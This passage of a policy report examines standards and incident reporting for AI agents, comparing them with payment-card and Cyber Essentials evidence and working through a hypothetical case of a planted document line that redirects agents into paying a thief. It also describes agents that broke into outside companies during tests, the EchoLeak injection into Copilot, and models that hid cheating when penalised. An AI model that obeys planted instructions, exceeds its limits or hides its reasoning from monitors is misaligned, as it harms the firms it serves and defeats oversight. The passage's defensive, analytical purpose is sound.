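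The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Firms have long known how to give each user a separate key or cut a machine off from the internet, and a standard requiring this for agents would probably still be sound in two years. Defences against prompt injection are still changing quickly. A standards body could require the settled measures now and publish only provisional advice on the rest.

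Zuckerberg objects to common rules at any stage. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta holds that no public or private body should govern AI and that each company should make its own products safe. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg objects because he thinks laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Meta did sign the Accord, but a promise to meet one's own internal standards is fairly close to Meta's position.

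Incentives work when a company suffers the consequences of its own failure. After losing its database, PocketOS had good reason to limit its coding agent's access. Incentives work less well when the loss falls on someone else, as it did on the three companies that Gemini broke into, or when nobody can see the whole problem. Anthropic and Google both wanted their tests to be safe, but neither could have learned from its own records that the other had the same trouble with the same contractor. A shared test for internet access would have given each of them a chance to catch the problem, though common rules would not have guaranteed it.

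### Who writes the rules

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Gomez accepts the need for guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. In the same report, Hassabis argues for industry funding because large-scale testing needs expensive experts and computing power. Both can be right, since the companies with the most money may be the only ones able to pay for the tests, and paying gives them influence over what counts as a pass.

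Standards pose the greatest risk to developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose a standard required a model's developer to be able to switch off any agent that uses the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers could do that, but a developer that has released its model for download could not, however careful it had been. If the standard instead required the agent's operator to be able to stop it, the operator could meet the requirement with either kind of model.

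Fixed costs can shut out small developers too. A 500,000-dollar audit would take 0.05% of annual revenue from a company that earns a billion dollars and 10% from one that earns 5 million. A fee that rises with revenue or a lighter check for less capable models would narrow the difference. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers will probably be outside the new body's first round of assessments, but that its rules could apply to them once their models are capable enough. They would then have to follow rules written by their competitors.

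Competing companies may also break antitrust law when they agree on how to develop their products, so Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption for work on safety standards. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and said this could look like "moat digging". Ferguson is also a vice chair of the government task force that agreed on the Accord's dates with the six companies.

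In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) goes further than Gomez, objecting that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions in private and arguing that any governing body has to be representative, transparent and accountable. Including Cohere in the decisions would not meet that objection. NIST's open comments and public drafts come closer to meeting it, but they are also part of the reason its overlay is taking so long. A company with a policy department can also answer many more consultations than a volunteer who maintains an open-source tool.

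### Revising outcomes and revising details

TechNet favors the approach used in aviation. It told NIST that aviation regulators set the results that a design must achieve and left manufacturers free to choose the design. A rule of this kind for the factory might read, "No agent may pay a new account until a person has confirmed it through a channel that agents can't alter." A more detailed rule might read, "Before the first payment to a new account, an employee must telephone the supplier on the number in the firm's records." The detailed rule would probably become outdated sooner, because it specifies the method of confirmation.

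| What changes | Outcome-based rule | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Banks introduce a better way to confirm accounts | Firms can adopt it at once if the rule's wording allows it | Firms must keep telephoning until someone revises the rule |
| Thieves learn to divert calls to suppliers | The text still applies, but firms may not notice that their method has stopped working | Firms can comply fully and still lose money |
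| An assessor visits | Has to judge whether the firm's method works | Looks for a record of the call |
| Another firm reports a loss | The text may need no change, so nothing alerts other firms | A revision tells every firm exactly what to do differently |

An outcome-based rule therefore needs fewer revisions, but much of the work of revising moves to the tests. A rule that agents must resist planted instructions could stay the same for ten years, while assessors would have to replace the planted instructions they use in tests whenever attackers found better ones.

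The failures at Irregular support including some detail in a standard. Everyone involved already wanted the test agents to stay off the internet, so an outcome-based rule would have given them no new information. A detailed rule requiring a connection check before each run might have prevented the break-ins. The main standard, which needs consensus, could state the required outcome, while a dated annex could contain such checks and be updated by a smaller group within weeks of an incident.

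## Whether cybersecurity standards have reduced breaches

Standards for AI agents are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent harm. Cybersecurity standards have a longer record. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, dates from 2004, and the UK's Cyber Essentials from 2014. There is fairly good evidence that firms with certain basic controls have fewer breaches, but much weaker evidence that certification itself reduces breaches.

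### PCI DSS and the card companies' contracts

Any business that stores, processes or transmits card data must follow PCI DSS. Its requirements include replacing default passwords, encrypting card data sent over public networks, limiting access to people who need it and testing systems regularly. An industry council writes the standard and the card companies enforce it, according to Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

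The card companies hold the bank that handles a shop's card payments responsible for the shop's compliance, and Visa charges any penalty to that bank. How closely anyone checks a shop depends mainly on its size, as the levels in Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) show.

| Mastercard and Maestro payments a year | Yearly check |
|---|---|
| More than 6 million | Full assessment by an approved outside assessor or a certified employee |
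| Over 1 million, up to 6 million | Questionnaire; some versions also need an assessor |
| Over 20,000, up to 1 million online | Questionnaire, which the shop's bank reviews |
| Fewer | The shop must comply, but a questionnaire is optional |

If a large shop doesn't comply, Mastercard can charge up to $25,000 for the first violation in a year and up to $200,000 for the fourth. It can also stop the shop from taking its cards.

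The rules become stricter after a breach. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) gives a firm three days to report a suspected breach. Visa can make the firm hire a forensic investigator who has not worked for the firm in the past three years and who sends the findings directly to Visa. Failing to meet these duties can cost the firm up to $100,000 per incident. Mastercard gives a breached shop 180 days after the investigation to prove that it fully complies, and may move even a small shop to the top level of checks. Visa can use anonymised details of a breach in security alerts to warn other shops.

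### Cyber Essentials and its five controls

Cyber Essentials is much shorter and covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malware and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a firm fills in a questionnaire, a board member signs it and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year.

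Cyber Essentials is voluntary, but the UK government requires a certificate for some contracts, such as those involving personal information. The *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting, found that 35% of users named government contracts as their main reason for joining.

A firm that fails the assessment gets no certificate and can't win contracts that require one. A certified firm that is attacked may get help instead of a fine. Certified UK firms with a turnover below £20 million can opt into free insurance that covers up to £25,000 and includes 24-hour support. These firms therefore have more reason to admit a breach than firms that expect a penalty.

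Assessors issued 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to June 2025, according to the UK government. That is still a small share of British organisations. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that about 31,000 organisations, fewer than 1% of those eligible, had a certificate in February 2024. About 31% of large businesses were certified, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten employees.

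National breach figures are therefore of little use for judging the scheme. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins reports the same figure from the 2026 survey. If 1% of businesses were certified and certification stopped every attack on them, the share reporting a breach or attack would fall only from 43% to about 42.6%.

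### How strong the evidence for Cyber Essentials is

In February 2026 the UK government said that organisations certified under Cyber Essentials had made 92% fewer insurance claims in the previous year, "proving it works". A minister had already used the 92% figure as proof in October 2024, in the government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. In an earlier comparison, based on claims from 2022, the figure was 80%.

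According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the figure comes from the insurer that provides the free policy. Pye Tait Consulting says the earlier comparison was between certified and uncertified organisations with the same policy. This is better than comparing firms with different cover, but certified firms get the policy free, whereas the others presumably bought it. A firm that pays for insurance may expect more incidents, and may be more likely to remember its policy when one happens.

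Pye Tait Consulting cite two technical studies by Such and colleagues. In the first, from 2015, the five controls dealt with 99% of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. In the second, from 2019, the controls fully dealt with 69% of the 137 weaknesses that applied to at least one of the firms studied, and partly dealt with another 29%.

These percentages do not measure the share of real attacks that the controls would stop. Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) points out that the 2019 study assumed firms would install updates on time and picked the weaknesses at random. Real attackers choose weaknesses that give them the most for the least effort, and they exploit only about 5% of those known.

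Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation didn't count attacks, because they can be rare and firms may not report them. It surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. The two groups were similar in size and location, but Pye Tait Consulting did not match them in detail. Among users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection, but organisations without certificates were about as confident in their own security.

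The evaluation also asked firms that used the scheme to manage supplier risks whether they had noticed fewer incidents. 8% had, 35% had not and 57% couldn't tell. On the day the evaluation came out, the minister said that organisations which require certificates from their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". The survey is weak support for that claim, though the minister may have had other data.

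### The selection problem

Certified firms may have fewer breaches because careful firms are more likely to seek certificates. Suppose 500 careful firms each have a 4% chance of a breach in a year, and 500 careless firms each have a 12% chance. If most of the careful firms get certified and most of the careless ones don't, certified firms would have a lower expected breach rate even if the certificate had no effect.

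| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 400 firms, 16 breaches | 100 firms, 4 breaches |
| Careless firms | 100 firms, 12 breaches | 400 firms, 48 breaches |
| All firms | 500 firms, 28 breaches (5.6%) | 500 firms, 52 breaches (10.4%) |

Certified firms have 46% fewer breaches, although certification did nothing. Someone who compared careful firms only with other careful firms would find no difference.

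Pye Tait Consulting's survey suggests that many Cyber Essentials users would have adopted its controls anyway. Users rated how fully they would have adopted each of the five controls without the scheme, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. These ratings may be too high. One large company said it had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, and that nobody would have been monitoring them without Cyber Essentials. But 26% of users also followed ISO 27001, a broader international security standard, compared with 11% of other organisations, so many users probably took security seriously already.

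Selection is unlikely to explain the whole 92% gap. In a simple example like the one above, selection can't produce a gap larger than the one between careful and careless firms, so careless firms would have to make claims at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones, which seems like a lot. The five controls probably account for some of the gap, and firms' size or willingness to claim may too. But if certified firms would have adopted the controls anyway, little of the gap is due to certification.

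Selection effects can also make effective controls look useless in a simple comparison between firms. Woods and Seymour note that financial firms invest in the best controls but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them more.

A randomised trial would separate the effect of certification from that of selection. The government could pick several thousand uncertified firms, offer a random half of them free certification with technical help, and count breaches in both halves for a year or two. It would have to compare all the firms offered certification with all those that weren't, because comparing only the firms that accepted would reintroduce selection bias.

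If half the firms accept and certification cuts their yearly breach risk from 10% to 6%, the risk across the whole group that received the offer would fall to 8%. The trial would need about 3,200 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, which is small compared with the number of certificates issued each year. Both groups would need the same monitoring, or certified firms might report more breaches simply because they had become better at noticing them.

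Following the same firms over time is a cheaper option. The UK government's *Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey Wave Five* does this with medium and large businesses and wealthier charities, and is designed to link their practices to later incidents. Researchers can compare a firm with itself before and after a change, which removes the effect of differences between firms that stay constant. But if a firm gets certified in the same year it hires its first security manager, the survey can't easily show which of the two helped.

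### Which controls go with fewer breaches

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies of real organisations, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. They compared how controls ranked within each study because the studies measured different things. Reducing how much of a system attackers can reach and installing security updates quickly ranked highest.

The insurance broker Marsh compared firms' answers about eleven security controls with their later claims. Firms that "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off functions they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. For managing privileged access, the next best control, the figure was 2.92. The insurer Coalition found that firms running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. These are correlations, and Marsh tested each control separately, so firms that hardened their systems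 may also have had better security in other ways.

Firms that required a second proof of identity at login, known as multi-factor authentication, were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69% paid, compared with 81% of other firms). Multi-factor authentication doesn't help a firm restore files from a backup, and Woods and Seymour suggest that the firms using it were less likely to pay because they were better run.

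Studies of multi-factor authentication also disagree. Microsoft found that it cut the risk of losing control of an account by 99%, yet in Marsh's study it had the weakest effect of the eleven controls. Marsh's clients may face more skilled attackers, or may have introduced the control unevenly, leaving some accounts unprotected. An attacker needs only one such account to get in.

Woods and Seymour conclude from results like these that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that rules requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The first point is well supported, but the second goes further than the evidence. A weak result may mean only that a yes-or-no question is a poor measure of a control. If so, a standard that requires a proper test could still reduce risk. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, whose data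 they use, though most of the practices they recommend are not things an insurer or software company can sell.

They prefer public support for the people who maintain systems. In the US, for example, CISA publishes a catalogue of weaknesses that attackers are known to have exploited, so firms can fix those first. A rule to fix every weakness by a deadline would waste effort on the 95% that nobody exploits.

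### Breaches at firms that had passed

Some companies have passed a security assessment and still had large breaches. The American retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. About two months later, thieves entered its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took about 40 million card numbers. Heartland, a payment processor, passed its assessment in April 2008 and in January 2009 disclosed a breach that exposed roughly 130 million card numbers.

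These cases show that a passing PCI DSS assessment can be wrong or go out of date within months. They don't show that the standard is useless, since nobody knows how many breaches it has prevented. The standard is also hard to evaluate because every business that handles cards has to follow it, which leaves no natural comparison group.

The card industry has sometimes defended its security standard in a way that lets no breach count against it. In 2009 a Visa executive said that no breached firm had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. But investigators who look for a lapse after a breach will often find one, and they might find similar lapses at firms that thieves never attacked. A fair test would examine breached and unbreached firms equally closely.

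Certification to one standard also doesn't guarantee that an organisation meets the basic controls of another. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of its five basic controls.

### What carries over to groups of agents

The most successful controls have close equivalents for agents. The table gives some of Marsh's results, with the nearest equivalent in the filter order.

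| Control in Marsh's study | How many times less likely a claim was | Nearest equivalent for the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | Remove tools and connections the purchasing agent doesn't need |
| Managing privileged access | 2.92 | Give the payment agent a key for one payment to one account |
| Monitoring devices | 2.23 | Watch what the agents do while they run |
| Staff training | 1.76 | Teach employees to question new bank details |
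| Email filtering | 1.56 | Filter planted instructions out of documents |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | Confirm a new account by telephone |

The numbers don't carry over to multi-agent AI, and the ranking of measures may not either. In the filter order, the telephone call would have saved the money, although the equivalent measure ranks last in the table. Limiting access probably still helps, because it caps the loss whether a thief steals a key or deceives the agent that holds it.

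Controls that keep intruders out are less likely to help against fraud that doesn't require a break-in. Woods and Seymour give the example of a faked video of a company's chief executive, which none of the controls they reviewed would stop, because the faker doesn't need to enter the company's network. The thief in the filter order doesn't need to either, so the factory could hold a valid Cyber Essentials certificate and still pay the wrong account. An assessor checking the scheme's access control requirements might have caught the password that the agents shared, but only if the assessor had treated agents as users.

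A yearly audit also suits agents poorly, because a firm may need to repeat its tests whenever it changes a model, tool or trading partner. The outside auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire will face the same problem. PCI DSS already requires some repeat testing, with scans for weaknesses every three months and after any significant change.

Card companies have also reduced their reliance on audits. Mastercard excuses shops from the yearly proof of compliance if, among other conditions, at least 75% of their card payments go through chip terminals, which make stolen card data harder to reuse. Similarly, a payment service used by AI agents could refuse to pay any account that nobody has confirmed. This control would apply to every firm using the service, including small firms that are never audited.

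Audits of single firms also miss what happens between firms. Target's assessment did not stop thieves from using a contractor's login. Separate assessments of the factory and the supplier would not show how their agents deal with each other, so someone has to test the two together.

Card companies can demand cooperation of this kind because every payment passes through their networks and every bank involved has agreed to their rules. No organisation has that position among firms that use agents. The payment company in the filter order comes closest, since it has a contract with the factory and could require a joint test before it pays a new supplier. But it has no contract with the supplier, and it would see only the part of the deal that involves money.

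## Recording an agent incident so that others can learn from it

Separate audits of the factory and its supplier would miss what happens between their agents, and so would separate breach reports. A typical breach report covers how an intruder got in, what they took and what the firm has repaired. In the filter order, nobody broke into the factory. The factory might truthfully report only that its payment agent sent 5,600 dollars to the wrong account after a valid approval, and that finance now checks bank details. Another firm could copy the new check, but it would not learn that a line in a document can redirect a sales agent.

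### Why a breach report falls short

An agent incident involves many steps, and some of the evidence is short-lived. Pustozerova and colleagues note that manipulated text may be in an agent's context (everything its model can process at that moment) only temporarily, before or during the incident. So an investigator who examines the purchasing agent the next morning may find nothing wrong with it.

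Running the agent again may not help either. Participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents pointed out that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov. Suppose the sales agent obeys the planted line in 20% of runs. One replay would miss the problem four times out of five. An investigator would need 14 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.8^14 is about 4%. Those 14 replays would also be a weak test of a repair, because an agent that still obeyed the line in 5% of runs would get through all of them without a failure about half the time.

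Replaying an incident also requires the agent as it was at the time. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity told the workshop that investigations fail unless a firm has recorded, before the incident, what it needs to reproduce it, according to the abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). That includes the exact version of the model and the software around it, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

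The workshop's participants said that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control the technical records, and that how a customer bought a system can limit the customer's access to those records during an incident. They wanted contracts to include audit rights, notification duties and commitments to preserve evidence. If the factory bought its purchasing agent through a reseller, it may have no contract with the company that runs the model.

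At the workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services disagreed with the view that agents need a new discipline. He argued that responders can follow the same cycle of preparation, detection, containment and review, as long as they list their AI systems in advance and decide which logs they will need. He seems right about the order of the work, but the incident record still has to contain information that few breach reports include.

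### What belongs in the record

Pustozerova and a co-editor gathered the views of 23 experts from companies and universities and drew up a preliminary list of 17 elements for reports on agent security. They do not decide which elements should be mandatory.

The parts of the list on the agent's autonomy, its tools and the layout of the group each compare what the design allowed with what happened. For example, the payment agent may have been designed to ask a person about any new account, but an employee in a hurry had switched the question off. A report that described only the design would make the control look useless, when it had been switched off.

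An incident record needs to include what the agent read from memory as well as what it wrote. Suppose the purchasing agent saves the false account number in March and first uses it in June. The June trace begins with the agent reading its own notes, and only the March entry links the number to the supplier's offer. A version number is enough for data the agent can't change, but Pustozerova and colleagues recommend keeping a full copy of any data it can write to.

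The record of delegation should start with the person or agent that began the task and show which identity made each tool call. It should also describe the trust boundaries, the points where one part of the system checks what another sends instead of accepting it. Without these details, an investigator can't easily tell a malicious agent from an honest one that received bad data. Pustozerova and colleagues want the record to include every message between agents, along with the protocol and its version, because a failure may arise only from the agents' exchange, even if each agent works as designed.

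Some raw records mean little to an outsider. A log might show only that an agent clicked on a certain spot on a web page, so someone has to work out and record that the agent pressed "approve". The list also includes the authentication tokens that agents used. Anyone who stole a log containing a working token could use it, so a firm would do better to record an identifying number for each token instead of the token itself.

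### Causes, and the evidence for them

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the evidence that would confirm them. They borrow the idea of a chain of causes from accident investigation and sort the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

In the filter order, a system factor is that the sales agent's software doesn't screen documents for planted text. The planted text itself is a contextual factor. The cognitive error is that the purchasing agent treated an unconfirmed account number as a fact, which Ezell and colleagues would class as a failure of understanding. The term describes a visible flaw in what the agent did, as distinct from a failure to notice something, choose well or carry out a choice. It implies nothing about whether an agent has a mind.

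Ezell and colleagues apply the method to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email with hidden instructions extract private data from the assistant. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. From the public accounts, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software had neither detected the incoming instructions nor stopped the data from leaving. They could not tell whether the model had misclassified the instructions as a user's request, or had identified them as coming from elsewhere and followed them anyway. A developer would probably fix those two faults differently, and outsiders can't check whether Microsoft's fix addressed the right one.

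Pustozerova and colleagues describe the earlier framework, by Ezell and colleagues, as one for non-security incidents, which is a little unfair because prompt injection is one of its main examples. They would have firms also record reads and writes to memory, delegation and trust boundaries, and the structure of a group of agents and the messages between them. Ezell and colleagues are clearer about who should see what. Their reports would include redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of the tools, while firms would keep the complete logs for investigators who ask.

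### A model record for the filter order

The table combines the two approaches for the version of the order in which the thief plants only a false account number. The times are made up.

| What to record | Entry | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 5,600 dollars went to an account that isn't the supplier's | Factory, payment company |
| Times (UTC) | Document read 09:02; offer sent 09:05; approval 09:11; payment 09:12; supplier asked for its money 30 days later | All three firms |
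| Versions | Model, software and settings of each agent | Each firm and its model provider |
| Layout | Designed: sales, purchasing and payment agents. Actual: the same, with no helper agents | All three firms |
| Source of the false data | A line in a document that the sales agent read; copy attached | Supplier |
| Memory | Purchasing agent saved the number in its supplier notes at 09:06 | Factory |
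| Tools | Document reader, approval form and payment service, with inputs and replies | Each firm for its own agent |
| Autonomy | Designed: finance approves each order. Actual: finance saw the amount but not the account | Factory |
| Delegation | Employee to purchasing agent to payment agent; authority for one payment | Factory, payment company |
| Trust boundary | Purchasing agent accepted anything in a signed message from the supplier | Factory |
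| Messages | Signed offer; payment instruction | Sender and receiver of each |
| Missing control | Nobody telephoned the supplier about the new account | Factory |
| Instructed by | An attacker, identity unknown | Supplier |
| What is still dangerous | The document, and the number in the purchasing agent's notes | Supplier, factory |

No firm could fill in the table alone. The factory has most of the entries but lacks the one that explains the others, the line in the supplier's document.

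The version shared with outsiders needs much less detail than this. It could leave out the firms' names, the price and the account number. It would keep the route (a document, a signed offer, an unconfirmed payment), the missing control and a test that others can run, such as sending their own purchasing agent an offer with a changed account number. If a clerk had stopped the payment, the record would need only one more line, on what stopped it. Even "the clerk happened to remember the old account" is worth recording, because it shows that no control worked.

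### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for control incidents. The practices cover an incident from start to finish, and National Law Review sets them out in five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisation | Limit agents' access; run drills; start only when senior leaders accept the risk |
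| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Protecting the monitors | Watch the model, its software, the computer and the network; attack the monitors as a test |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep logs, model weights and rejected actions; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Rebuild from clean copies; write down the risk that remains |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Share timelines and transcripts with those affected; report near misses |

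The request to keep records of rejected actions is a good one, because if an agent tries nine blocked addresses before it finds an open one, a firm that logs only successful connections will miss nine warnings. The agencies also suggest "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes where it shouldn't. To check the facts afterwards, they recommend using people and models from a different family than the model under investigation, presumably because a model from the same family may have the same blind spots.

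Incidents during training need extra care. The agencies warn against recovery procedures that reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect later. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide what they were doing.

Reports to the government should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it damaged. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also want firms to publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

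### What counts as a control incident

Under the agencies' definition, a control incident requires significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's explicit or implicit limits. An action can therefore count even if the operator never specifically forbade it.

The agencies want to know whether the agent itself departed from its task, so an attacker's instructions count as instructions. This rule excludes the diverted filter payment, and would also exclude a payment by an agent whose model an attacker had secretly altered.

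The co-founder of the security company Mitiga objected in TechRadar that this leaves out too much. The practices are written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but the organisations that rogue agents broke into were doing neither. Many firms use agents built by others, and planted instructions are one of their main worries. The agencies' monitoring list also omits identity systems. These record the accounts and keys an agent uses in other people's systems, and the records are valuable because the agent doesn't write them.

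The agencies ask laboratories to notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, including third parties that were not the final target. A victim can also report the event to CISA as an ordinary intrusion, as the Mitiga co-founder recommends. But the practices give the victim little help with its own investigation, and a laboratory can revoke only the credentials it controls.

Another objection is that it may be unclear during an incident whether an attacker is behind it. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, an identity security vendor. The article argues that an agent's intent is usually unknown at that point, and that the investigator has to work from an identity, its permissions and a list of actions.

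There is still a good case for the narrow definition. Existing rules already cover attacks on AI systems. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, notes that an AI system that is the victim or target fits the working definition of a cybersecurity incident that NIST shares with CISA. The old definition did not cover an agent that goes wrong by itself. Counting both kinds of incident together would also make the total misleading. Suppose firms report 90 planted instructions and 10 uninstructed actions in one year, and 180 and 10 the next. The total nearly doubles, but the number of uninstructed actions stays the same.

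The definition therefore works well for sorting reports but badly for deciding whether to send one. A firm that has to establish the cause before reporting may wait for weeks or decide that its case belongs to another scheme. A common form could avoid this by including a field like the "instructed by" row in the filter record and accepting "unknown" as a first answer.

### Seeing and stopping an agent

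NIST's report on the May workshop, IR 8621, covers attacks as well as malfunctions. Ordinary network and device monitoring can miss a planted instruction, so the more than 400 participants wanted firms to record activity in the "reasoning layer", which includes the text a model writes while it works out what to do. In the filter order, that text might show when the purchasing agent accepted the new account.

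An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match the process that produced an action. An investigator should compare the reasoning with what the agent did and with logs from the systems it accessed.

To contain an incident, the workshop's participants focused on withdrawing the agent's permissions. Cancelling the payment agent's key stops the payments wherever the agent is running, while disconnecting its computer may achieve little if the key works from elsewhere. A firm can cancel keys quickly only if it knows every key the agent holds, so participants stressed up-to-date lists of agents, models, identities and outside suppliers.

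A firm may also shut down more than it needs to. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that a firm that can't see how far an incident has spread may suspend its entire system. The factory, for example, might halt all purchasing because of one bad document.

NIST plans to examine whether its guides to log management and to sharing threat information need updating for AI. MeriTalk reports that the agency has set no deadlines for this work.

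### Storage costs and missing evidence

Agents produce a lot of data to store. According to Lebanon24, BeyondTrust found that coding agents had asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 user requests. That is nearly ten commands per request, not counting everything the agents read.

CISA's August 2026 logging guidance offers a way to limit the cost. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), the baseline for US federal agencies is six months of logs that staff can search immediately and a year that they can retrieve, so older records can move to cheaper storage. CISA also warns that logs with unreliable timestamps or missing details may be useless in an investigation. It treats AI outputs as derived data, not as authoritative records of events, which is a good reason for firms not to replace original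 traces with AI summaries.

Many firms keep much less. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Such agreements protect privacy but may leave investigators without a record of what the model received and produced.

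TechRadar's contributor argues that logs, which are typically kept for 90 days, can be gone before a victim hears of an incident. The 2026 cases only partly support this. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip after 81 days and the Australian agency heard about its breach after 84, so with 90-day logs they would have had nine and six days left to save the evidence. Google's public confirmation came at least 110 days after the break-ins, too late for any victim that had not heard earlier. If logs had been kept for only 30 days, all of the evidence would have been lost, whereas six months would have been enough in every case.

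EU law requires logs from some AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that an attacker who plants false data gradually may go unnoticed for longer than that. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or would do more harm, for instance when an agent can make purchases. By that reasoning, the factory should keep its payment agent's traces longer than those of an agent that drafts newsletters.

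### Private data, false logs and attacks on reports

A complete trace may contain customers' emails, passwords and trade secrets. Participants at the NIST workshop acknowledged that keeping prompts and tool records for investigators conflicts with protecting the information they contain. National Law Review advises firms to reconcile the October practices with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. It also notes that the practices don't mention legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. A firm may therefore run its investigation through its lawyers, which would give it good legal reasons to share very little.

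Pustozerova and colleagues propose that standard reports use fixed categories instead of free text, with each category broad enough to contain many reports. "Purchasing agent, manufacturing, fourth quarter" would hide the factory's identity, while "air-filter purchase, 14 October" might reveal it. But categories can also be too broad, and another firm would learn almost nothing from "payment error". They therefore propose different levels of detail for the public, for people trying to reproduce the incident and for courts.

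Publishing only totals can still reveal one firm's loss. Suppose a sharing body publishes the sum of all losses once five firms have reported. A competitor files four invented reports of 1,000 dollars each and waits for the factory to file its own. When the body publishes a total of 9,600 dollars, the competitor subtracts its 4,000 and learns that the factory lost 5,600. To prevent this, the body would have to verify who is reporting or add random noise to its totals.

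Attackers can also exploit a reporting scheme by designing an attack that leaves no trace in the fields the form covers, or by targeting a firm precisely because it will have to reveal something confidential in its report. If AI agents write or analyse the reports, the reports can carry an attack too. The line that fooled the sales agent is evidence, so someone will paste it into the record, and an analyst's agent may read it as an instruction.

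An agent may also alter its own logs, or an attacker may do it. One common defence is to link the entries. For each new entry *e*ₙ, the logging software calculates a short fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *H* is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the factory sends its latest fingerprint to the payment company every hour, the payment company can tell if the factory later rewrites the earlier entries. The method can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it or whether the software failed to log an event.

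### When the firms disagree about the cause

Even with complete and honest logs, the three firms may describe the incident differently. The factory will say that the supplier's agent sent it a false account number. The supplier will answer that no sensible buyer pays a new account without a phone call, and the payment company will say that it received a valid order. Pustozerova and colleagues accept that there may be no single truth about an incident involving people and agents, only several versions of it.

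Some disagreements between firms' logs have technical causes. If the supplier's clock runs four minutes fast, its offer will seem to have left at 09:09, three minutes after the purchasing agent saved the offer's account number. An analyst who trusted both clocks might conclude that the number came from somewhere else. Matching the copies of a signed message in both firms' logs would expose the error.

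Others come from asking for one cause when there are several. Investigators can test each candidate by replaying the order with a single change. Removing the planted line, making the sales agent ignore it, or adding the telephone call would each have prevented the loss, so the record should include all three changes and the firm that could make each one. That list is more useful to other firms than a verdict on who was to blame. The verdict still matters to the three firms involved because it may decide who bears the 5,600-dollar loss. This gives the supplier a reason to withhold the document, and without it the other two firms can trace the false number only as far as a signed offer.

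## How sharing bodies in cybersecurity and aviation work

A record of the filter order helps other firms only if somebody shares it. The supplier has a reason to withhold its document, and the payment company may not want customers to know that it sent money to a thief. Banks and airlines have faced the same reluctance for decades. Banks can report incidents to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a private body for firms in one industry. In US aviation, people report incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator.

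### One report in the financial sector's ISAC

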